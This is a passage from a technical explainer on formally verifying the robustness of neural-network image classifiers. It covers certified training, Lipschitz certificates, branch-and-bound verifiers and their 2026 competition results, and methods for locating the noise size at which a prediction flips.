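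The practical question is now where such constraints are worth the extra computation. Shmuel and Katz generate them for only a small selection of neurons and keep ordinary linear bounds for the rest. They select the neurons using the rules by which verifiers decide where to split, since those rules are already meant to find neurons with poor bounds. Their addition to the Marabou verifier solved 49% more problems than the basic version and reduced the running time by 17%. The test networks were fully connected MNIST classifiers, so the gain may be different on larger convolutional networks. α,β-CROWN also adds constraints, called cutting planes, to its linear bounds.

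### Training a network to have tight bounds

The tightness of a bound depends on the network as well as the verifier. IBP multiplies the radius by |W| at every layer, so smaller weights along the paths that noise takes give narrower intervals. Neurons that stay on or off throughout the noise set are linear there and need no relaxation. Certified training is a search for weights with these properties that computes the bounds inside the training loop.

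Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error, on clean images. Adversarial training reduces the loss on images found by an attack, but the attack may miss the worst image, so this loss can be too low. Certified training calculates the loss from guaranteed lower bounds on the margins, so it is never lower than the true worst case. Training can reduce this loss only by making the network easier to certify. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports that only 1.45% of the neurons are unstable in a small network trained with IBP.

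The loosest bounds, from IBP, usually work better for training than tighter ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to IBP bounds changing more smoothly and continuously with the weights, which makes them easier to optimise. Training with IBP alone reduces accuracy a lot, so recent methods combine it with attacks. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss. SABR applies IBP only to a smaller box around the adversarial image found by an attack. SABR's training bounds therefore don't cover the whole noise set, which is acceptable because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

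De Palma's comparison shows what is lost when a network is trained to be certifiable. He first trained a teacher network adversarially, then trained a second network of the same design with a certified loss that also favored internal features close to the teacher's. The certified accuracies in the table are for the first 500 test images.

| Images and box | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
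|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | adversarially trained | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | certifiably trained | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | adversarially trained | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | certifiably trained | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | adversarially trained | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | certifiably trained | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |

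CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller box, certified training raised the share of images certified as robust from 1.2% to 64.4% and lowered clean accuracy by less than seven points. The teacher may be robust on far more than 1.2% of the images, since it withstood attacks on most of them, but the verifier could not prove this within ten minutes per image.

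With the larger box, the loss in accuracy rises to 23 points, which is a lot to give up for little protection against sensor noise. As calculated earlier, a box of 8/255 on an image of this size contains independent Gaussian noise 99% of the time only if the standard deviation is at most 1.72/255. A network that is right on only 55% of clean images would be of little use with a camera, however robust it was certified to be.

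Imitating the teacher recovers a little of the lost accuracy. At ε = 2/255, it raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, compared with the same loss without a teacher. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy hardly changed. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this noise size, where networks with built-in sensitivity limits do better.

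Such small differences are hard to interpret when papers report only one setting per method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore compare whole trade-off curves between clean and certified accuracy. They searched automatically over each method's settings, including the learning rate, the training noise and the balance between attack and bound. They found that many published results came from poorly tuned settings and that recent progress was smaller than claimed, particularly for larger boxes. SABR was generally best when clean accuracy had priority and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did, so the choice between them depends on how much clean accuracy a developer is willing to give up.

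Training time is another drawback. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* reports that the small IBP network took 77 minutes to train, though it has only four layers, and that adversarial training alone takes far less time. The IBP network was right on 61.47% of clean images.

### Margin divided by sensitivity

A Lipschitz certificate needs no separate bound for each neuron. It rests on one number L, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output can move for a given movement of the input:

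‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all images x and y

The norm here is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Suppose the top score leads the next one by M. To make the two tie most cheaply, noise must lower the first by M/2 and raise the second by M/2, which moves the output by M/√2. The prediction is therefore safe for every input change shorter than

M / (√2·L)

If the network outputs the margin as a single number, the certificate doesn't need the √2 factor. In the two-pixel network, the first layer stretches every input change by exactly √2, the ReLUs never stretch a change, and adding their outputs stretches it by at most √2. Multiplying these factors gives L = 2. The clean margin is 1, so every image within 1/2 of the clean image is safe. This radius is exact because the margin reaches zero at (0.5, 0).

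The safe region is a disc, and the corners of the box are √2·ε from its centre. The disc therefore covers the box for ε up to about 0.354, slightly more than linear bounds can certify. The advantage does not carry over to real images, since with 784 pixels the corners are 28ε from the centre.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all layers worked well here because the first layer stretches every direction equally. In an ordinary deep network, the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, so the product can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Computing the true constant is NP-hard, so designers of Lipschitz networks build the layers to keep the product close to it.

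Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, did this for networks that label every pixel of a picture. They started from DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, and constrained its linear layers to be orthogonal so that they do not enlarge changes in their input. Where several branches join, they scaled the result to keep the Lipschitz constant unchanged. They also replaced the usual normalisation layers with ones that only shift the values. They excluded attention-based designs because standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant.

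One run of the network gives every pixel a safe radius R. Each radius assumes that the noise affects only that pixel, but the limit L applies to the whole output, so noise that flips several pixels must split its effect among them. Noise of size ε can flip a set of pixels only if the sum of their R² is at most ε². The method sorts the pixels by R and adds up R² from the smallest until the total reaches ε². The remaining correct pixels give a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the picture. The true minimum may be higher, because some output changes that the calculation allows may not correspond to any input.

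The researchers tested the method on 1024 × 1024 pixel pictures from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. For noise of Euclidean length up to 0.1, the certified pixel accuracy was 81.80%, and each picture took about 0.1 seconds. Randomized smoothing, which runs a network many times with added noise, certified 83.13% but took about a minute per picture. At length 0.17, smoothing certified 84.84% and the Lipschitz method 77.34%. The smoothing results come from 100 pictures and allow a small probability of error, whereas the Lipschitz results are deterministic and cover the whole test set.

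Averages over all pixels hide what happens to small objects. For the class "person", Massena and colleagues bounded the overlap between predicted and true pixels, divided by their combined area. This score was 47.37% without noise. The guaranteed minimum fell to 31.76% at length 0.01 and to 3.83% at length 0.1, where the certified accuracy over all pixels was still above 80%. These are lower bounds, so an actual attack might do less harm, but at length 0.1 the certificate guarantees almost nothing for pedestrians. The guarantee was similarly weak for polyps in medical images, where the network could miss up to 61% of the polyp pixels at length 0.1 without violating it.

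The constraints also reduce ordinary accuracy. A constrained network trained for accuracy alone labelled 92.07% of pixels correctly, compared with 94.41% for the same design without constraints. The overlap score averaged over all classes fell much further, from 64.55% to 51.80%. The constrained network was still too brittle for useful certificates, so the researchers trained the certified networks with a loss that gives up more accuracy for larger margins.

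The certified noise is very small for a picture with about 3.1 million colour values. With those values on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of the certified length, 0.1, could alter one value by 25 brightness levels out of 255, or all of them by 0.014 levels. Rounding the picture to whole brightness levels changes it by a length of about 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 3.28/255, the lowest estimated for the finished phone pictures in SIDD, changes it by about 23, more than 200 times the certified length. The certificate does not cover pictures with that much noise, though the network may well label them correctly.

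## Complete verification by splitting into cases

The two-pixel network is safe on the box with ε = 0.4, where its smallest margin is 0.2. Linear bounds cannot prove this, because they give a lower bound of only −0.2. A complete verifier proves it by splitting the problem into cases, each with fewer neurons to relax.

### One linear function per case

If a verifier assumes for every neuron that it is on or that it is off, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Each assumption also limits the case to the images for which it is true. The two-pixel network has four cases:

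| h1 | h2 | Images in the case | Margin | Smallest margin at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 1 − x1 − x2 | 0.2 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 1 − x1 + x2 | 0.2 |
| on | on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 1 − 2·x1 | 0.2 |

Each minimum in the last column comes from solving a linear program, which standard algorithms do quickly even with many variables. The smallest, 0.2, is the exact minimum over the box.

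A network with N ReLUs can have 2^N cases, which makes checking them all infeasible, as *Learning to Split* (2025) points out. With 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90 cases. Neurons that are always on or always off throughout the noise set don't add cases, so a network with few unstable neurons is much easier to verify.

No known method avoids this growth on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a solution is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated this result for ReLU networks in *Reluplex*, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The original argument did not rule out that every counterexample might need an enormous number of digits, which could make it slow to check.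 Sälzer and Lange instead check a list of on/off states. Given the list, a linear program decides whether a counterexample with those states exists and, if so, finds one of manageable length.

The hardness proof turns 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a network. The task in 3-SAT is to find true or false values that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition has a form such as "A or B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one value is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The property can also exclude values between 0 and 1. Two more ReLUs per value compute |a − 1/2|, which for a from 0 to 1 equals 1/2 only at 0 and 1, and the property can require that result. A fast verifier for all such networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

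Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays this hard with a single hidden layer and one output. But solving it takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however many pixels the image has. Individual problems can also be easy. One set in the 2026 verification competition encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each with up to 100 variables, as networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved them all.

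### Reluplex and the mixed-integer encoding

Before 2017, verifiers built for neural networks could handle perhaps one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues' Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that starts from tentative values and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output. Their values may temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and the algorithm repairs them as it would any other violated constraint. It splits a neuron into its two states only when repairs don't resolve the violation, and many neurons never need a split.

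Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems on these networks with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, though on newer hardware.

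Another early approach passes the problem to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input sum z lies between l and u, and let a be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Its output h then satisfies

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

For a = 1, these inequalities force h = z, and for a = 0 they force h = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities reduce to the ReLU triangle. A mixed-integer solver therefore starts from the same relaxation as linear bound propagation and then branches on a. α,β-CROWN still uses this encoding for smaller networks and gets tight ranges for z from bound propagation.

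### Branch and bound

Nearly all leading verifiers now combine case splitting with fast bounds, a method called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN begins with an attack, because a counterexample would end the search. If the attack fails, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole noise set. If the bound is negative, it picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases, and bounds each one. It discards the cases with a positive bound and splits the others again. When no case remains, the property holds.

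On the two-pixel network at ε = 0.4, the bound for the whole box is −0.2. Suppose the verifier splits h1 first. In the "off" case, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2. In the "on" case, h1 equals x1 + x2, but the bound is still −0.2 because h2 is relaxed. The relaxed margin reaches −0.2 at (0.4, 0.4), but the network's actual margin on that image is 0.2, so the image is not a counterexample. The verifier then splits h2. The margin is 1 − x1 − x2 if h2 is off and 1 − 2·x1 if it is on. Neither falls below 0.2, which completes the proof with three cases instead of four. The saving is far greater in a large network, because one positive bound can verify every combination of on and off states for the neurons not yet split.

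At ε = 0.6, the bound for the whole box is −0.8. This time the image (0.6, 0.6) has a true margin of −0.2, so it is a counterexample. The flip threshold therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

The bound for each case must account for both the fixed neuron states and the images those states exclude. In the modified network from the previous section, the margin is 0.1 + h1 + h2 − x1, which never falls below 0.1. With both neurons off, the margin is 0.1 − x1, which can be as low as −0.3 over the whole box with ε = 0.4. This bound is negative even though the case has no neurons left to split. But both neurons are off only when x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, which rules out every positive x1.

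β-CROWN brings these constraints into bound propagation. It adds each of them to the margin with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

m ≥ 0.1 − x1 + β1·(x1 + x2) + β2·(x1 − x2)

On every image in the case, both added terms are zero or negative, so the right-hand side remains a valid lower bound. With β1 = β2 = 1/2, the pixel terms cancel and the bound is 0.1. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can search for good ones by gradient ascent, as it does for the slopes α. This avoids solving a linear program for every case, and a graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

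The verifier can also add cutting planes, such as the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2ε from the previous section, and derive more of them from the search. Suppose it proves a case safe with ten neurons fixed, and the proof still works when only three of them are fixed, all as on. Then no counterexample in the noise set has all three on. In the mixed-integer encoding, this condition becomes a1 + a2 + a3 ≤ 2, which the verifier can add to every other case. BICCOS, a component of α,β-CROWN, infers cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search.

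Another addition discards the parts of a case that the bound has already proved safe. The α,β-CROWN team introduced this method, called Clip-and-Verify, in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In the two-pixel network at ε = 0.4, back-substitution gives m ≥ 0.2 − x1, which is positive wherever x1 is below 0.2, so only images with x1 from 0.2 to 0.4 remain. On this smaller box, the input sums of both neurons range from −0.2 to 0.8 rather than from −0.8 to 0.8. This makes the triangles tighter and raises the bound to 0.04. Two bound computations therefore prove the property without any split. The developers say that the method more than halved both the problem size and the running time on a set of control problems.

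### Which neuron, and which case, comes next

The order of splits does not matter in the symmetrical two-pixel network, but in general a bad choice can double the work. *Learning to Split* gives an example in which fixing one neuron as off settles that case immediately. Splitting another neuron only determines whether x1 or x2 is larger, so both cases need further splits. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning to learn which neuron to split.

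Most verifiers use a fixed rule to choose which neuron to split. BaBSR scores every unstable neuron with a quick estimate of how much a split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the neurons with the best scores, tries splitting each, and keeps the split that improves the bound most. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the default in α,β-CROWN is a version of FSB with a short list of candidates. The paper also describes a rule for smooth activations such as the sigmoid. That rule uses linear bounds from the candidate neuron back to the input as a shortcut. A sigmoid has no on and off states, so each split only narrows the range on which the verifier must relax it. The argument that the search ends once every neuron is fixed therefore doesn't apply to such networks.

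Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extended the trial splits to two levels. They did so only near the top of the search, where a bad split affects the most cases. One of their scores counts how many other neurons a trial split fixes. If it fixes p neurons in one case and q in the other, the score is

p·q / (p + q + 1)

A split with nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split with five in each scores about 2.3. The unbalanced split scores lower because it leaves one case almost as hard as before. If a neuron is on in both halves of a trial split, it is on in the whole case, so Marabou, one of the two verifiers tested, no longer needs to split on that neuron.

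The gains depended heavily on the verifier. In Marabou, the number of solved problems on one benchmark rose from 30 to 47 out of 235, the largest improvement that Davis and colleagues found. On four networks that classify digits, the change ranged from 3 fewer to 11 more out of 500. α,β-CROWN already used FSB and gained less. Across six image networks, it solved two more problems, and the average speedup on problems that needed splitting was 15% to 24%. The extra trials don't save time on easy problems. Marabou's time on one easy problem rose from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, while its time on a hard one fell from 538 to 66.

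Zhang and colleagues kept the choice of neuron the same and changed the order in which the verifier examines cases. Their tool, Oliva, prioritizes cases with many fixed neurons and a strongly negative bound, where a counterexample is more likely. One version always takes the highest-priority case, and the other sometimes picks a case at random to avoid getting stuck in an unpromising part of the search. The order matters most when the property is false, because one counterexample ends the search, whereas proving a true property requires settling every case.

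On 173 problems for a small convolutional network, the randomised version of Oliva solved 159, compared with 42 for ordinary branch and bound and 58 for α,β-CROWN. On the smaller of two digit networks, always taking the most suspicious case solved 95 of 100 problems, one fewer than the ordinary order. Much of Oliva's large advantage over α,β-CROWN may be due to the hardware, because the tests ran on a machine with eight processor cores and α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors. In the 2026 competition, two of the same researchers entered ACT, a tool with related search methods and support for graphics processors. It solved 49 of 200 CIFAR-100 problems, while α,β-CROWN solved 160.

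### Splitting pixels instead of neurons

A verifier can also split the noise set by cutting one pixel's interval in half. Each half gives every neuron a narrower range, which tightens all the relaxations. In the two-pixel network at ε = 0.4, cutting x1 at 0 gives a bound of 0.47 on the left half and −0.07 on the right. Cutting the right half again at 0.2 gives bounds of 0.28 and 0.04, which completes the proof with three boxes.

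Cutting x2 first would have left both halves at −0.07. The simplest rule is to halve the widest interval, but that doesn't determine which pixel to cut here because both intervals are equally wide. *Closing the Loop* criticises this rule for ignoring how the network depends on each input. An alternative rule, BaBSB, scores each input by estimating how much cutting it would improve the bound.

Pixel splitting needs more cases close to the flip threshold. At ε = 0.49 the smallest margin is 0.02, and even a verifier that always chooses the best interval to halve needs seven boxes. Neuron splitting still needs three cases. The number of pixels is a greater obstacle to pixel splitting, because halving each pixel's interval just once for an MNIST digit would produce 2^784 boxes, roughly 10^236.

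Pixel splitting works well with few inputs, partly because most on/off combinations of neurons are then impossible. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line. The lines for 300 neurons divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, so at most that many of the 2 × 10^90 combinations can occur. PyRAT, which came third in both the 2025 and the 2026 competition, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, another entrant, splits both at the same time.

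Whether splitting is practical depends mainly on how many inputs vary independently. If four blur parameters determine the whole image, a verifier can split the intervals of those four parameters, even if the image has thousands of pixels.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

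SuperSimple, another entrant, does no splitting. It runs an attack, then computes linear bounds, and stops if both fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below α,β-CROWN's total, but only 544 proofs. Attacks therefore find most of the known counterexamples without branch and bound, but most proofs need more than one round of bounds.

The 94% success rate overstates how well α,β-CROWN handles camera images. Nearly a third of the track's problems are sentence-classification problems with only 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of them. The table shows its results on eight sets of image problems.

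| Problem set | Networks and images | Problems | Proofs | Counter­examples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | two residual networks, small photographs in 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | one residual network, 200 classes | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | two small transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA | nine fully connected networks, digits and small photographs | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
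| YOLO | one small object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Certified training | six convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | three networks with two-valued weights or activations | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 | one large classifier of everyday photographs | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These sets make up less than a third of the track but contain 205 of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve. Network size alone does not explain which problems are hard. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, the most of any network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which let only a single pixel change. It also solved 99 of the 100 problems in the camera motion set, which covers only tiny movements.

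The percentages don't show what share of ordinary images a verifier can certify, because the proposers deliberately chose many difficult problems. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that simple linear bounds could certify. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and nobody produced a counterexample. The lack of counterexamples is weak support for those proofs, since the proposers had already removed every image on which their attack succeeded.

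The YOLO problems go beyond classification. The detector takes a colour picture of 52 × 52 pixels, divides it into a grid of 13 × 13 cells, and proposes five rectangles per cell, 845 in all. Let q_b(x) be positive when rectangle b still matches the original object on image x with enough confidence. The property from the first section is then

for every image x in N, max q_b(x) > 0, with the maximum taken over all rectangles b

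Proving that one rectangle always succeeds would be enough, but the property can also hold when different rectangles succeed on different images. A counterexample must therefore make all of them fail at once. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, compared with 8 for SuperSimple. The result is weak evidence about full-sized detectors, because the proposers replaced most of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and trained it adversarially.

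The certified-training problems come from the experiment in the first section with six networks, all of which the proposer trained with MTL-IBP. That experiment better shows what complete verification achieves on unselected images. The table gives the full results with the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and box | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
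| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A complete verifier can show whether low certified accuracy is due to loose bounds or to a fragile network. The standard network classifies 57.19% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but at 8/255 it is both correct and robust on at most 36.83%, a figure that counts every undecided image as robust. So on at least 20% of the test images, the network is correct without noise but has a real counterexample inside the box. No verifier could certify those images, so raising certified accuracy above 36.83% would require changing the network.

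At 2/255, more images remain undecided, so a better verifier could still settle some of them. Across all six networks, the runs that hit the time limit used almost 35 days of computing time without a result.

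## Locating where the prediction flips

A certificate for one box doesn't show how much more noise the network could tolerate. Of two images certified at 2/255, one may fail at 3/255 and the other only at 20/255. These images have different flip thresholds, where the flip threshold is the smallest noise size at which the noise set contains an image with a changed prediction.

The definition needs a family of noise sets N_r that grow with the noise size r, so that each set contains all the smaller ones. Boxes with a growing half-width ε form such a family. So do the unequal boxes for shot noise, with half-widths t·√(a·x + b), if t grows while a and b stay fixed. The threshold in t then measures tolerance in standard deviations of the sensor's own noise. For any such family, the flip threshold is

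r* = inf { r : N_r contains an image x with m(x) ≤ 0 }

where inf is the greatest lower bound. If no set in the family contains such an image, the threshold is infinite. There can be only one threshold, because a counterexample in one set also lies in every larger set. Every size below r* is therefore safe, and every size above it is unsafe.

The prediction can flip and then flip back along a single path through the images. Suppose that haze of thickness s gives a network the margin |s − 0.3| − 0.1. The prediction becomes wrong at s = 0.2, which is the flip threshold, and is correct again once s exceeds 0.4. The network would pass a single test at s = 0.5, but the noise set "haze of thickness up to 0.5" includes the images it gets wrong.

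### Halving the bracket

Any noise size at which a sound verifier proves safety is a lower bound on the threshold, and any counterexample gives an upper bound. In the two-pixel network, linear bounds certify every box with ε below 1/3, and the counterexample (0.6, 0.6) rules out ε = 0.6. The threshold lies in the bracket between them. A complete verifier can narrow the bracket by bisection, which means running it at the midpoint. A proof raises the lower end to that point, and a counterexample brings the upper end down to it. To shrink a bracket of width w to a width of at most δ takes

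⌈log₂(w/δ)⌉ queries

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The bracket from 1/3 to 0.6 is about 0.267 wide, so a precision of 0.001 takes nine queries. The first, at 0.467, gives a proof, since the smallest margin there is 0.067. The second, at 0.533, gives a counterexample. The third, at 0.5, finds a smallest margin of exactly zero, which counts as a failure. From then on every query gives a proof, and the lower end climbs towards 0.5 through 0.483, 0.492 and so on.

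A counterexample can save some of these queries. Scaling (0.6, 0.6) back towards the clean image until the margin reaches zero gives (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the upper end to 0.5 before the complete verifier has run. Many other counterexamples are equally near, because with ε = 0.5 the margin is zero along the whole right-hand edge of the box, where x1 = 0.5 and x2 ranges from −0.5 to 0.5.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used bisection to measure how close an attack comes to the true threshold. They trained a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, took ten images, and looked for the smallest change that would turn each digit into each of the nine others. An attack set the upper end of each search range, and Reluplex narrowed the range to 0.001. Only 38 of the 90 searches finished. In those, the changes found by the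 attack averaged 0.042, compared with an average true minimum of 0.038. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller, because the attack had settled in a local minimum. They then repeated the searches on an adversarially trained version of the network. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, the average minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, so the training had made the network more robust rather than merely making the attack fail.

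A timeout gives neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it leaves the bracket unchanged, but the search can still try sizes on either side. If the query at 0.467 had timed out in the two-pixel example, a proof at 0.4 and a counterexample at 0.533 would still give a correct bracket, though a wider one than planned. In such cases, Carlini and colleagues recorded the smallest counterexample found before the timeout, so their averages over all 90 searches are upper bounds, whereas a safety case would need the lower end of each bracket.

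Timeouts are most likely close to the threshold. The smallest margin is near zero there, so even a slight relaxation error makes the bound negative and forces more splits. The same difficulty appears when noise is measured by the number of altered pixels. *FocusBranch* (2026) reports results for 100 images on a network with 512 neurons, excluding at each pixel budget any image with a known counterexample at or below that budget. With three altered pixels, the verifier proved all 90 remaining images safe, in an average of 0.3 seconds. With six, it proved 29 of the remaining 46 safe, in an average of 54 seconds.

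Rounding in the computer's arithmetic also limits the useful precision. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recomputed every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the recomputed output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. In the two-pixel network, the smallest margin is within 0.0001 of zero whenever ε is within 0.00005 of the threshold, so the result of a finer bisection would depend more on rounding than on the network.

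### Searching for the nearest counterexample

Bisection asks the same question many times at different noise sizes. The mixed-integer encoding makes it possible to ask once, with the noise size as the quantity to minimise. With x_i for the change in pixel i, the program is

minimise e, subject to −e ≤ x_i ≤ e for every pixel, m(x) ≤ 0, and the constraints of every ReLU

For the two-pixel network, the answer is e = 0.5, and the solver may return any image on the edge x1 = 0.5. While it runs, the solver keeps its best counterexample so far and a lower bound from the cases still open, so even an interrupted run gives a range that contains the answer.

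Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found minimum changes for MNIST digits this way, 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. On average over 100 images, the best certified lower bound from faster methods was less than half the true minimum, even on small networks, and the gap grew with depth. Those methods predate the optimised slopes of α-CROWN, so current tools should do better. Attacks overestimated robustness. On one convolutional network with ε = 0.4, projected gradient descent produced errors on 39.22% of the test images, although errors were possible on 48.98%. It was far more likely to miss a counterexample when the image's threshold was close to ε, so a threshold estimated from attacks alone tends to be too high.

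GeoCert grows a ball around the clean image until the ball touches a decision boundary (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019, *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*). Each on/off pattern of the network's ReLUs corresponds to a region of images with flat walls. GeoCert starts in the region that contains the clean image, computes the distance to each wall, and queues the walls from nearest to farthest. If the nearest wall only marks where a ReLU switches, the algorithm enters the region behind it and adds that region's walls to the queue. If the nearest wall is a decision boundary, its distance is the threshold. At every earlier step, the distance to the nearest wall in the queue is a lower bound on the threshold, and this bound never decreases.

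Jordan and colleagues point out that ordinary bisection can't reuse the work of earlier queries, whereas GeoCert never restarts its search. But GeoCert may have to search exponentially many regions, and each wall may need its own linear program, though an upper bound from an attack rules out many walls as too far away. The two-pixel network doesn't show this difficulty, because all four of its regions meet at the clean image and the search ends almost at once.

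Other tools now use direct search too. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that a version of Marabou that directly minimises the change solves more problems than Tjeng's verifier on some benchmarks. They still chose bisection for their own measurements because it works with any verifier, and so benefits from every improvement in solving the fixed-size problem, which is the one scored in competitions.

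### Every flip along a line

For some sensor effects, a list of every point where the prediction flips is more useful than the distance to the nearest counterexample. Haze moves an image along a straight line, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows how to compute a ReLU network's output exactly at every point on such a line.

Along the line, the sum entering each first-layer neuron changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. The crossings cut the line into segments on which the first layer is linear. Each segment therefore enters the second layer as another straight line, and the algorithm cuts it again wherever a neuron in that layer switches. After the last layer, every score is linear between neighbouring cuts, and so is the lead of the correct class over each other class. The values of that lead at the two ends of a segment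 therefore determine exactly where it reaches zero.

The haze example above needs only two neurons, ReLU(s − 0.3) and ReLU(0.3 − s), whose sum is |s − 0.3|. Both switch at s = 0.3, so there are two segments, and the margin is linear on each. The margin is 0.2 at s = 0, −0.1 at s = 0.3 and 0.6 at s = 1. Interpolating between these values gives flips at s = 0.2 and s = 0.4 and proves that there are no others.

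The method is fast because a line crosses few regions. In a network with l layers of d ReLUs each, a line has at most on the order of d^l segments, compared with 2^(d·l) on/off combinations. For two layers of 100 neurons, that is about 10⁴ segments compared with 10⁶⁰ combinations. Most neurons never switch along a given line. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

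They applied the exact method to an ACAS Xu network, varying the distance of an aircraft approaching head-on. In the middle of a range where the network advised a weak left turn, the method found a stretch where the advice was a strong left, which their sampled plot of the same line had missed. A denser sample would have caught this stretch, but nobody knows in advance how dense a sample has to be.

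The guarantee covers only images on the line. Adding readout noise to the haze moves the image off the line, and the prediction could then flip earlier than at any point on the list. A tone curve or a blur moves the image along a curved path, so the method does not directly apply. A flip on the line is still a counterexample to robustness over any larger noise set that contains it.

### Thresholds measured image by image

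A network has a separate threshold for each image. Bosman and colleagues measured the distribution of these thresholds for 12 fully connected MNIST classifiers. They took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, dropped the ones each network misclassified without noise, and searched 200 box sizes between 0.001 and 0.399. This gave 2,301 thresholds, each a lower bound that is usually within 0.002 of a counterexample.

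Bisection over 200 values should take at most eight queries. On the training images it took 12.7 on average and 74 in the worst case, because queries ran out of time or memory and the search had to try other sizes. Finding a threshold took nearly three hours of processor time on average. Running two queries at once cut the average waiting time from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but used a quarter more processor time. It was faster because a proof at the larger size makes the query at the smaller one unnecessary.

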